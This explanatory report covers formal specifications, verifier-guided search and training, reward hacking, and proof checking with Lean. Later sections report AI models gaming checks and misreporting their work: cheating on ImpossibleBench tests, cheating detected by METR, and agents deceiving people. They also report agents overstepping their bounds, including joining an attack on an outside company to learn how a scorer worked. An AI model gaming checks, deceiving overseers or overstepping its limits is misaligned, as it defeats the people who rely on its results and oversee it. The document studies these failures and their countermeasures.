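The sorting specification is at level 3, and so are most necessary conditions and bans on particular harms. The rule that a car must keep its distance from whatever a network labels a person is at level 4. The hospital's rule combines level 3, for the approval, with level 1, for the pharmacist's judgement. People can use several specifications at once at any level above 0.

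The condition "if people implemented it successfully" matters because a higher level is not always safer. A level 3 rule that a generator never exceeds 400 MW may protect people better than a level 4 rule that depends on an unreliable network.

The level of "harm" on the ladder depends on how people try to specify it. A panel that judges whether a reply is harmful is at level 1, and a language model that applies a written policy against harmful replies is at level 2. A network trained to recognise harm would be at level 4, and a general definition in logic would be at level 6. Dalrymple and colleagues cite researchers who have made partial attempts at such a definition.

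They also explain why such a definition is hard to write. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone can depend on many facts about that person and the world, so the specification would need a very detailed model of both. People also disagree about borderline cases. The specification could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then someone would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. An easily measured substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until a system starts optimising for the substitute.

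### Soundness and completeness relative to intent

The match between a specification and what its author intended can be defined exactly. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, describe each as a set of pairs (x, y), in which y is an acceptable output for the input x. Let I be the set of pairs that fit the intent and F the set that the formal specification accepts. The specification is *sound* if F ⊆ I, which means that it accepts nothing the author would reject. It is *complete* if I ⊆ F, which means that it accepts everything the author would accept. It is faithful if it is both, so that F = I. (Lahiri uses the two words the other way round.)

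By these definitions, "the output is in order" is complete but unsound. If the intent is only that the robot arm never hits anyone, the rule about the locked cage is sound but incomplete.

A program's specification usually has two parts. The *precondition* defines which inputs are valid, and the *postcondition* defines which outputs are correct for a valid input. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the possible faults with a program that returns the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is missing.

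| Faulty specification | What it gets wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition requires each number to be larger than the one before | Rejects the valid list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | A program that fails on repeated numbers can pass verification |
| The precondition checks only the list's length | Accepts the unsorted list [3, 2, 3] | A correct program may fail, because it relies on the list being sorted |
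| The postcondition requires a position where the number appears | Rejects −1 when 24 is missing from the list | A correct program fails |
| The postcondition allows any position where the number appears | Accepts position 3 for the number 20, which first appears at position 1 | A wrong program can pass verification |

An overly strict precondition is easy to overlook because it makes verification easier. The proof succeeds, but it doesn't cover some of the inputs the program will receive.

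### Testing a specification

The most direct test for the faults in that table is to collect examples whose right answers are known and check whether the specification classifies them correctly. The examples should include valid inputs, invalid inputs, right outputs and wrong outputs. People tend to leave out the invalid inputs and wrong outputs, but only these can reveal that a specification accepts too much.

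Lahiri describes a method that alters correct outputs to make wrong ones, then scores a specification by the fraction of these it rejects. The method doesn't require a program. On the four wrong outputs in the sorting table, the three versions of the specification score 25%, 75% and 100%. The alterations should resemble mistakes that people or AI systems really make, because the score is only as informative as the alterations.

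Testing the specification against deliberately broken programs is also worthwhile. For sorting, these could include one that returns an empty list, one that returns its input unchanged and one that drops repeated numbers. If any of them passes, a requirement is missing. Real bugs are a harder test. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects.

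A computer can also look for counterexamples that the author did not think of. Given two candidate specifications, it can search for a case that one accepts and the other rejects, and the author can then decide which is right. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped develop, does something similar with programs. For the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", it might show the user a test in which [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2]. A user who rejects the test has settled that the result should not contain repeats, and TiCoder discards the programs that return [2, 2]. In a small study of 15 professional developers working on benchmark problems, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used the tool.

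Another test is to have someone who has not seen the original request translate the specification back into ordinary language. Lahiri's faulty specification for finding common elements would become "everything in the result is in both lists, and nothing appears twice". Comparing this with the original request makes it easier to notice that the specification allows the result to leave out elements the lists share.

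Someone still has to make the comparison carefully, and language models often miss errors of this kind. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge 191 of its own specifications that tests had already shown to be wrong. It approved 49 (26%).

Some faults in a specification show up only during verification. If nobody can prove that an apparently correct program meets its specification, the postcondition may be too strict or the precondition may lack an assumption that the program needs. If a proof is suspiciously easy, the author should check whether a trivial program would also meet the specification.

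### How well AI systems write specifications

Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark of 581 tasks to test whether AI agents can turn a problem stated in ordinary language into a faithful specification. The problems come from Codeforces, a programming competition website. The agents write their specifications for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs.

The competition is a good source of difficult examples because participants can "hack" each other's solutions. After a solution passes the official tests, a rival may submit an input designed to break it. If the website marks the input as invalid, the researchers use it to test whether a precondition rejects it. If the input is valid, they also take the attacked program's output and record whether the website's checker accepts it. On average, each problem has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 right outputs and 55 wrong ones.

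Verus specifications are logical statements that a computer cannot normally run. The evaluator therefore first tries to use Verus to prove that the specification accepts or rejects each example. If Verus can prove neither, the evaluator translates the specification into a program and runs it. A specification passes only if it correctly accepts or rejects every example.

Each agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem, and could see three of the examples, none of which was an invalid input or a wrong output. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. Many of their specifications failed because they did not compile, so these scores partly measure how well the models write Verus. If the researchers had tested only whether the specifications accepted what they should, GPT-5.3-Codex would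 have scored 77%. Some specifications left out conditions on the inputs, some rejected right answers, and others accepted wrong ones, such as a rectangle that was not the best.

The tests cannot find every error, and the problems are much smaller than real software projects. Wang and colleagues give an idea of how many errors tests miss. They work in Lean, where a specification can say, for example, that no shorter route exists. A computer can't test this directly if there are infinitely many routes. They therefore pair each such postcondition with a version a computer can run, and prove that the two agree on every valid input. They can then test the specification on any number of examples without a new proof for each one.

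Language models produced specifications and programs in this form for 3,037 of 3,109 problems from the website LeetCode. Nearly all had passed the tests and a review by other language models. When Wang and colleagues tried to prove that the two versions of each postcondition agreed, they found errors in 31 problems, or 1%, mostly in the version that the tests never run.

One of the researchers then reviewed 300 problems by hand and found errors in 21. An attempt to prove the programs correct exposed one more. Nine of the errors were misunderstandings that appeared in both versions of the postcondition, so proving the versions agreed could not have revealed them. In all, about 7% of the reviewed problems needed correction, in the specification or elsewhere.

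Wang and colleagues also used the tests to train Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. They counted a specification as acceptable if it passed both the tests and a review by language models. On the 300 reviewed problems, training raised the model's rate of acceptable first attempts from 4.5% to 65.7%, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5. Two of the researchers checked 100 acceptable specifications from the trained models and confirmed 90. All the errors they found concerned which inputs were valid.

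With a sample of 100, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 17%. Even 10% is high for a project that needs many specifications. If a project has 20 specifications and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 12%.

### Whether formalising intent is the bottleneck

Lahiri argues that the main obstacle to reliable software is now *intent formalization*, which means translating what users want into specifications that a machine can check. AI systems write code faster than people can review it, and the code looks plausible even when it is wrong. Tools for testing and proving programs have matured over decades, but they are useless without a specification. Better proof tools will not solve this problem, because only the user can say whether a specification is right.

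He doesn't think every program needs a complete specification. For a casual script, a few tests covering the ambiguous parts of the request may be enough. More important code can have conditions that are checked as it runs, or a full specification and a proof that the code meets it. Some fields have special languages for writing specifications so complete that software can generate the program from them. A system called 3DGen has used one of these languages to turn the prose standards for 20 network data formats into verified programs that read data in those formats.

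The benchmarks give mixed evidence on whether specifications are harder to write than programs. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a working program for 153 of the 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. But it wrote the programs in Python, which is far more common than Verus. Wang and colleagues used Lean for both tasks. On their own problems, Claude Opus 5 got 93% of programs and 58% of specifications right on the first attempt. On Verina, an older set of 189 problems, it got 57% of programs and 78% of specifications right.

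Lahiri makes a stronger case for checking specifications than for writing them. If a model writes 90 good specifications out of 100, its user doesn't know which 10 are bad. Wang and colleagues spent an average of $0.65 per puzzle on the models that wrote the specifications and programs, and still needed a person to find misunderstandings that the tests and proofs had missed.

Writing a specification is harder when there is more than one user. A grid operator, a hospital and a household may disagree about how much to pay to reduce the risk of a blackout. Ammann treats such disagreement as part of the specification problem and wants ways for the people affected to deliberate over acceptable risks and combine their preferences. Her programme also funds tools that show people the edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification.

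### "Do not help spread a virus"

Critics of formal approaches to AI safety object that the properties people care about most are far beyond anyone's ability to specify. For example, to prove that a chatbot will not help terrorists spread a virus, someone would have to define "virus", "terrorist" and "help" in terms of its input and output text. Nobody can even define "dog" in terms of a picture's pixel values. The best available definition is whatever a trained network recognises as a dog, and using it means trusting the network instead of checking it.

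Having another AI system write the definition doesn't remove the difficulty, because people would still need to know that the definition was right, and they couldn't know this if it ran to thousands of pages of mathematics. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help by suggesting specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two of them differ. This should make people's work easier, but even experts can miss errors in a short specification.

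Dalrymple and colleagues argue that narrow products need only narrow specifications. Drawing on work by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, they give the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Its specification doesn't have to define "terrorist" or "help", because it applies to every order, whoever sends it and for whatever reason. They also suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time.

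This reply works for machines whose dangerous actions people can list, but it is weaker when the list has to be open-ended. A simple specification is enough for a synthesiser that only has to block a fixed set of sequences. If it has to block anything that could be used to harm human health, the specification needs a model of how molecules cause disease, which Dalrymple and colleagues include in their fuller version of the proposal.

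The objection still holds for a general chatbot, which can give harmful advice on any subject in countless wordings. For now, people must rely on human judges or learned components to decide what counts as help. People can prove that a particular synthesiser will refuse a listed sequence even if a chatbot told someone to order it, but this does not stop the chatbot from giving other dangerous advice.

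## Steering search and training with a checker

People can *filter* a system's answers by having it produce thousands of candidates and keeping only those that a checker accepts. They can also use the checker's verdicts as the reward in training, so that the system learns to produce more answers that the checker accepts. In both cases, the checker's mistakes matter far more than in a single check.

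### Evaluator-driven search

AlphaEvolve, the coding agent that helped with the power-flow problem, combines filtering with repeated improvement. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain the idea with a puzzle about networks. The aim is to join 50 points with as many links as possible without creating a closed loop of three or four links. The search goes as follows:

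1. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores any candidate. Here it counts the links and subtracts a penalty for each short loop.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better-scoring programs so far, and a language model writes altered versions of them.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores the network it produces.
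4. The best of the new programs join the pool, and the search returns to step 2.

There are 2¹²²⁵ possible networks, a number with 369 digits, but checking any one of them is easy. A network has a loop of three exactly when two linked points share a neighbour, and a loop of four exactly when two points share at least two neighbours. The evaluator can therefore test for both by counting the shared neighbours of all 1,225 pairs of points.

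For most problems, the researchers evolved programs that search for an answer instead of programs that construct one directly. Each program runs for a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, and is scored on the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. The search programs are often hard to interpret, but anyone can examine the objects they find.

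Gómez-Serrano's team tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system slightly improved on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas his team needed a day or two. On one simple problem, beating the published record cost a few dollars in language-model use.

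Some problems, unlike these, don't come with clear scores. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The choice of score also affects how fast the search goes. For a problem about cylinders that all touch each other, Georgiev and colleagues used a score based on the distances between cylinders. This worked better than counting the touching pairs because it gave credit for cylinders that almost touched.

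A construction that scores well on tested examples may still fail on others, so it needs a proof. In the finite-field Kakeya problem, the task is to build the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction in a space with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve searched for constructions that scored well on many large primes, which left infinitely many primes untested. For a three-dimensional construction, a second AI system wrote a general proof, and a third turned it into a form that the proof checker Lean accepted. The four-dimensional proof was too hard for the third system, so the researchers checked it by hand.

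In newer systems such as *AgentDiscover* (2026), a coding agent runs the search. It decides what to try next, writes its own tools and runs experiments before it submits a candidate. The verifier still scores the candidates, so its quality matters more as the agent becomes more capable.

### The arithmetic of selection

The network evaluator makes almost no mistakes, but most checkers make them more often. Suppose a checker passes every right answer and 0.1% of wrong ones. The table shows what happens when it checks a million candidates.

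| Candidates that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The checker is the same in every row. If *p* is the share of candidates that are right and *f* is the soundness error, the share of accepted answers that are right is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Once *p* falls below *f*, most accepted answers are wrong. Harder requests therefore need a sounder checker, because fewer candidates are right. When only one candidate in a million is right, getting back to 91% means reducing the soundness error from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10 million.

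Producing more candidates doesn't help, because it adds right and wrong answers in the same proportion. Stopping at the first accepted answer doesn't help either. In the last row, such a search stops after about 1,000 candidates on average, nearly always with a wrong answer. Passing a test that about 1,000 others failed is therefore almost no evidence that the answer is right, though it looks like strong evidence to the user.

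Picking the highest-scoring candidate causes a similar problem, because its score is often too high. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. Some of the tasks came from programming contests, where the search uses scores from public tests but the contest ranks programs on private ones. When they scored the winning programs on the private tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that gains on the public tests did not carry over. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

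### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which leaves the language model unchanged, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains the model, using a program that checks each answer. In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same task, say eight. If two pass, they get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average is 0.25. The training program then adjusts the network to make the two above-average answers more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, no answer is better than average and the model learns nothing from that task.

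Using a checker to steer search and training works well when the checker is accurate, and it underlies much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. If the checker is faulty, training with it is worse than using it only to filter outputs, because training makes the checker's errors more frequent.

Suppose a model's honest answers pass the checker 30% of the time, and once in a million attempts the model uses a trick that always passes. A checker used only as a filter would accept about one trick for every 300,000 honest answers. Now suppose each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to how often it passes. The ratio of tricks to honest answers then grows by a factor of 3.3 per round. After 12 rounds tricks outnumber honest answers, and after 16 they make up 99.6% of all answers. The 0.1% in the table was measured on an untrained system's mistakes, so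 it is weak evidence of the error rate after training.

In real training, honest work usually improves too, and if it starts passing the check every time, the trick loses its advantage. The danger is greatest on hard tasks, where honest work keeps failing.

This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, usually summarised as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. A checker's score may match what people want on ordinary answers but not on unusual ones, and optimisation favours the unusual answers that the checker scores too highly. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an AI system raises its reward in this way while doing worse at the real task.

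### Measured cases

Measuring reward hacking requires a second, better score, which is usually unavailable. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that has one. A small language model explains why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. The program uses only ten features of a request, so a computer can check all 124,416 combinations of their values to find exactly which features settled each decision. The true score is high when an explanation names those features and no others.

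The researchers trained the same model on the true score and on several flawed ones, and recorded the true score throughout. The true score started at 0.731.

| What the reward measures | Final reward | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| The true score | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Whether the explanation names the features that matter | 0.974 | 0.692 |
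| Whether the explanation states the right decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The second and third rewards don't penalize naming irrelevant features, so the model learned to name more of them. An explanation that names eight features when only three matter gets full marks on the second reward but has a true score of about 0.55. The fourth reward failed because nearly every answer already stated the right decision, which left nothing to learn in 137 of 150 training steps. Random errors in the reward weakened the training but didn't teach the model to name irrelevant features, and an AI judge did no harm.

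The researchers repeated the experiment with the second reward in ten other set-ups. In all ten, the model ended up with a lower true score than one trained on the true score. The difference varied a lot and was more than two standard errors in seven cases. The models are small and the task is narrow, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the figures.

*Reward hacking* also occurs when AI judges mark answers against a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models trained on medical and scientific questions. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the reward rose sharply, while the marks given by a stronger reference panel improved much less and then levelled off. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the reward and the panel's marks stayed close. Even so, between 15% and 28% of the criteria that this judge newly marked as met during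 training should not have been, and these figures are lower bounds because of how they were counted.

Finished models can show the same behaviour. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. It told models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass the tests only by cheating. When one test was altered, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks based on real software projects but on only 2.9% of short programming puzzles. On puzzles whose tests contradicted each other, a strict prompt to stop and report flawed tests cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, but o3, another OpenAI model, still cheated on 33% with the same prompt.

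Cheating persists in newer models and outside the artificial tasks of *ImpossibleBench*. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the length of task, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

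METR also studied agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds on hard tasks in order to finish them, or to appear to. According to a newsletter article, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest evaluation tasks. METR knew of no cases outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes a joint investigation by METR and Redwood Research into a July 2026 evaluation that led to an attack on an outside company. It reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

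An AI system can exploit a flawed checker without wanting to deceive anyone. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit evaluators that tested a condition only at sample points when it should have held everywhere. They responded by designing the evaluators more carefully.

### Training for legibility

When people do some of the checking, a system can be trained to produce answers that they find easy to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school mathematics problems, using a *prover-verifier game*. They trained a small network, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a larger network, the prover, for producing solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct. In its "helpful" role the prover had to produce correct solutions, and in its "sneaky" role it had to produce incorrect ones. They then trained the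 verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

The sneaky role deliberately uses Goodhart's law to find the verifier's errors so that further training can correct them. Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People working under time pressure also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although they took no part in the training. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a prover trained only to be correct.

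The method depends on knowing the right answers, because the verifiers in such games learn from correctly labeled examples, as *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) points out. The paper studies a harsher setting in which a model earns reward for declaring a statement derivable, or a program correct, without a certificate and whether or not the claim is true. It also cites evidence that producing a counterexample can be harder for models than solving the problem, which is a bad sign for schemes that rely on a weaker model to catch a stronger one's mistakes.

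A later paper, *Neural Interactive Proofs*, puts prover-verifier games into a more general framework. Debate, in which two systems argue before a judge, is closely related to these games. Arunkumar and colleagues mention a 2026 method by Hase and Potts that rewards a model when a simulator can use the model's reasoning to predict how its answers would change in other circumstances.

Developers are more cautious about training the reasoning a model produces before it answers. The four companies METR studied told METR they had not intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible, and METR counts that in favour of being able to monitor the reasoning. A reward for clear-looking reasoning could produce text that satisfies a reader without showing how the model reached its answer.

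### Countermeasures and their costs

The easiest precaution is to test the checker before training begins. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality for 60 situations, then counted how often each reward scored the worse of two explanations higher. The true score never did. The reward based on whether the named features were enough did so 20.8% of the time, and the reward based only on the decision did no better than chance. These error rates, together with a short trial run and whether a reward tended to score too high or too low, predicted which kind of failure would follow. But the researchers had to think of including explanations with irrelevant features, and they could be sure which explanation was worse only because they had an exact score.

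#### Checks withheld from training

A check that isn't used in training or search can reveal that the reward has diverged from the real goal. The private contest tests showed this for Pelleriti and colleagues, and the reference panel showed it for the medical and scientific questions. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model's reward rose while its correctness fell, and using audits to correct the training reversed the decline.

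Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from models reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but also made the models do worse on ordinary tasks. Letting the models read the tests without changing them restored their performance on ordinary tasks, but stopped only some of the cheating. A withheld test also becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose between models. If they train 100 versions of a model and keep the one that does best on the withheld test, they need another test to measure how good that version is.

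#### Several independent checkers

If two independent checkers each accept 0.1% of wrong answers, only one wrong answer in a million will pass both. In the hardest row of the earlier table, this leaves one right answer and about one wrong one, so the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 0.1% to about 50%.

However, independence is hard to get. If half of the wrong answers that fool the first checker also fool the second, 500 of them remain and the share is only 0.2%. The same wrong answers may well fool two language models trained on similar text, and training against both rewards any error they share. A second checker also rejects more right answers. If two independent checkers each reject 10% of right answers, together they reject 19%.

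#### Bounded optimisation

People can also limit how hard a system optimises. Suppose one output in a million from a trusted but mediocre process is harmful and gets the highest possible score. Someone who generates 5 million outputs and picks the highest-scoring one has a 99.3% chance of choosing a harmful one. If they instead choose at random from the top-scoring 1%, the chance is at most 1 in 10,000, because this method makes no output more than 100 times as likely as it was under the original process. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, calls a system that chooses this way a *quantilizer*.

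The same limit applies to good answers. If the right answer is also one in a million, choosing from the best 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, so the method helps little with the hardest requests. Stopping training early has a related drawback. The model trained under the weak judge peaked at step 200, but the peak wasn't visible in its reward, and it took a better judge to find where to stop.

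#### Specifications that can be fully satisfied

If the operator of the three-station grid asks for any acceptable plan that costs at most £28,500, the search ends when the solver finds the £28,000 plan. If she asks for the cheapest plan instead, the solver might keep looking, and the checker would accept a cheaper plan only because of an error in the checker.

From the start, the model earned almost all of the reward for stating the right decision, so training put little pressure on it. As a result, its true score fell only from 0.731 to 0.714, but the model also gained nothing from the training. A specification that can be fully met protects people only if meeting it is good enough, and the first answer that meets it may still exploit a fault.

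Someone also has to set a threshold that can be met without cheating. If the operator set it at £27,000, only faulty plans could meet it, just as models can pass the tests in *ImpossibleBench* only by cheating. Because people won't always know what is achievable, a system needs an acceptable way to give up. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on software tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The option also slightly lowered performance on ordinary tasks, and someone has to answer the requests for help.

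A mathematical theorem is the clearest example of a specification that can be fully satisfied. A proof is either valid or not, and further optimisation can't make a valid proof more valid. But a system optimised to prove a theorem that is too hard for it may still exploit errors in the proof checker, and people have found such errors.

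## Obtaining a proof and checking the checker

People can accept a proof from an untrusted source if a program they trust has checked it. The source can use any method to find the proof, including guessing.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula applied this idea to software in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). He wanted a computer to be able to run machine code from a stranger safely. One existing method was to monitor the code as it ran, which slowed it down. Another was to accept only code with a trusted signature, but a signature shows who supplied the code, not what it does. Necula's method requires the stranger to supply a proof:

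1. The person who will run the code publishes a safety policy. For example, the code may read memory only within the data it receives.
2. The stranger sends the code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's own software reads the code and works out exactly what must be true for the code to obey the policy.
4. A proof checker tests whether the supplied proof establishes that statement. If it does, the code runs without further checks.

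Suppose the code filters network packets of at least 64 bytes and reads the byte at position 23, counting from 0. The statement to prove is that 23 is less than the length of every packet, which follows because 23 is less than 64. If someone tampers with the code so that it reads position 80, the recipient's software works out a new statement, that 80 is less than the length of every packet. This is false for a 70-byte packet, so no valid proof of it exists and the recipient rejects the code.

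Necula and Peter Lee had tried the method on packet filters in 1996. Checking a proof took one to three milliseconds, and the computer had to do it only once, before the filter first ran. The proofs did not show that a filter picked out the right packets, so one that discarded everything could have passed.

The software in step 3 belongs to the trusted base, because an error there could lead the recipient to accept a proof of the wrong statement. Andrew Appel noted in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001) that this software was 23,000 lines of C in one commercial system. He proposed defining the policy directly in terms of what each machine instruction does, so people could rely on a much smaller checker.

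### Proof assistants and their kernels

A *proof assistant* is a program for writing and checking formal proofs, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq). Proof assistants contain too much proof-searching code for anyone to keep it all free of errors. *Computational Logic* (Paulson, 2017) describes a solution that Robin Milner pioneered in a system called LCF, where users can add their own proof-searching code without putting correctness at risk. Only a small part of the system, the *kernel*, can certify a theorem. A mistake elsewhere may cause a proof to fail, but it can't make a sound kernel certify a false statement.

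Lean works in a similar way. *Lecture 14* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes it as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted *proof terms*. A proof term is an expression that records which rules and earlier theorems a proof uses and what it applies them to.

For example, suppose an AI system has to prove that the dispatch program for East never outputs more than 400 MW. The program ends by outputting the smaller of 400 and a calculated figure *x*, so the statement to prove is min(*x*, 400) ≤ 400. Lean's library already contains the theorem that min(*a*, *b*) ≤ *b* for all whole numbers *a* and *b*. The AI system can supply a proof term that applies this theorem with *x* for *a* and 400 for *b*. The kernel makes the substitution, gets min(*x*, 400) ≤ 400, and accepts the proof because this matches the requested statement. If the AI system had used 300 for *b*, the result would have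 been min(*x*, 300) ≤ 300, and the kernel would have rejected the proof.

The user doesn't need to know why the AI system chose that theorem, because the kernel's check doesn't depend on the reason. A longer proof may have millions of such steps, but the kernel checks each one in the same mechanical way.

People have used proof assistants to check arguments they did not fully understand. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal proof of one of his own theorems, because he still had small doubts after working on it for much of 2019. Johan Commelin led a team that verified the proof with only minor corrections. According to a presentation by Lean's developers, the team both checked and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

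### Proofs too long to read

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people believe a proof because mathematicians have read it, explained it to colleagues, simplified it and used the theorem in their own work, not because it is formally correct. This process tends to expose errors. Nobody does this with proofs about programs, because those proofs are long and dull, so De Millo and colleagues concluded that people had little reason to believe them. They also objected that real programs have long, complicated specifications and keep changing.

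Social scrutiny is not very reliable either. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, but they used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases, and many mathematicians were uneasy about a proof that nobody could check by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which Coq checked the whole argument, including the cases. Readers then had to trust Coq, which many people used and examined, instead of a program written for a single proof.

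Such proofs have since become far longer. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify, according to SiliconANGLE. In August 2026 Anthropic's AI system Claude, working largely autonomously, produced a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. It used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, describes as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. People and AI agents can work on different parts of the tree at the same time.

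Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of Lean, or 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. A person who read one line every five seconds for eight hours a day would need more than six years to read all 13 million. The proof relies on Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and is more than five times its size.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, told Anthropic that the proof makes no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics. Readers can check this claim without reading 13 million lines, because the statement of the theorem fits on one line and Lean can list every axiom the proof uses.

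De Millo and colleagues were right that nobody would read proofs like this. But people can now scrutinize the kernel and the shared definitions, on which thousands of proofs depend. More than 750 people have contributed to Mathlib, and if a definition there is wrong, someone is likely to notice when an expected theorem turns out to be false. A definition written for a single project gets much less attention. The objection about specifications still applies, since a kernel can't check whether a statement covers everything that matters.

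A proof that nobody can follow also explains very little. In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues hope that proof assistants can help reconcile precision with intuition in mathematics. People who only need to know that a theorem is true don't need the intuition.

### Proofs and programs written by AI systems

AI systems can now write mathematical arguments faster than experts can review them, so it matters which ones come with formal proofs. Only some of OpenAI's 2026 releases did. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that each of ten results published on 1 August had a Lean proof. In September, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI fully formulated its Navier–Stokes result in Lean. People can therefore check it without relying on the 166 pages that mathematicians found hard to read.

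On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many, but not all, had Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warned the unformalised results could contain errors. If, for example, 300 manuscripts had no formal proof and 5% of those were wrong, experts would have to review all 300 to find the 15 with errors. For the manuscripts with Lean proofs, someone would still have to check that each formal statement matched the manuscript's claimed result.

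To produce verified software, an AI system has to write a program and prove that it meets a specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12,504 formal specifications. Off-the-shelf language models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so these figures don't show how the languages compare. Dafny and Verus also leave much of the proof to automatic solvers, whereas Lean proofs usually need more detail. On the easier task of verifying an existing Dafny program, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

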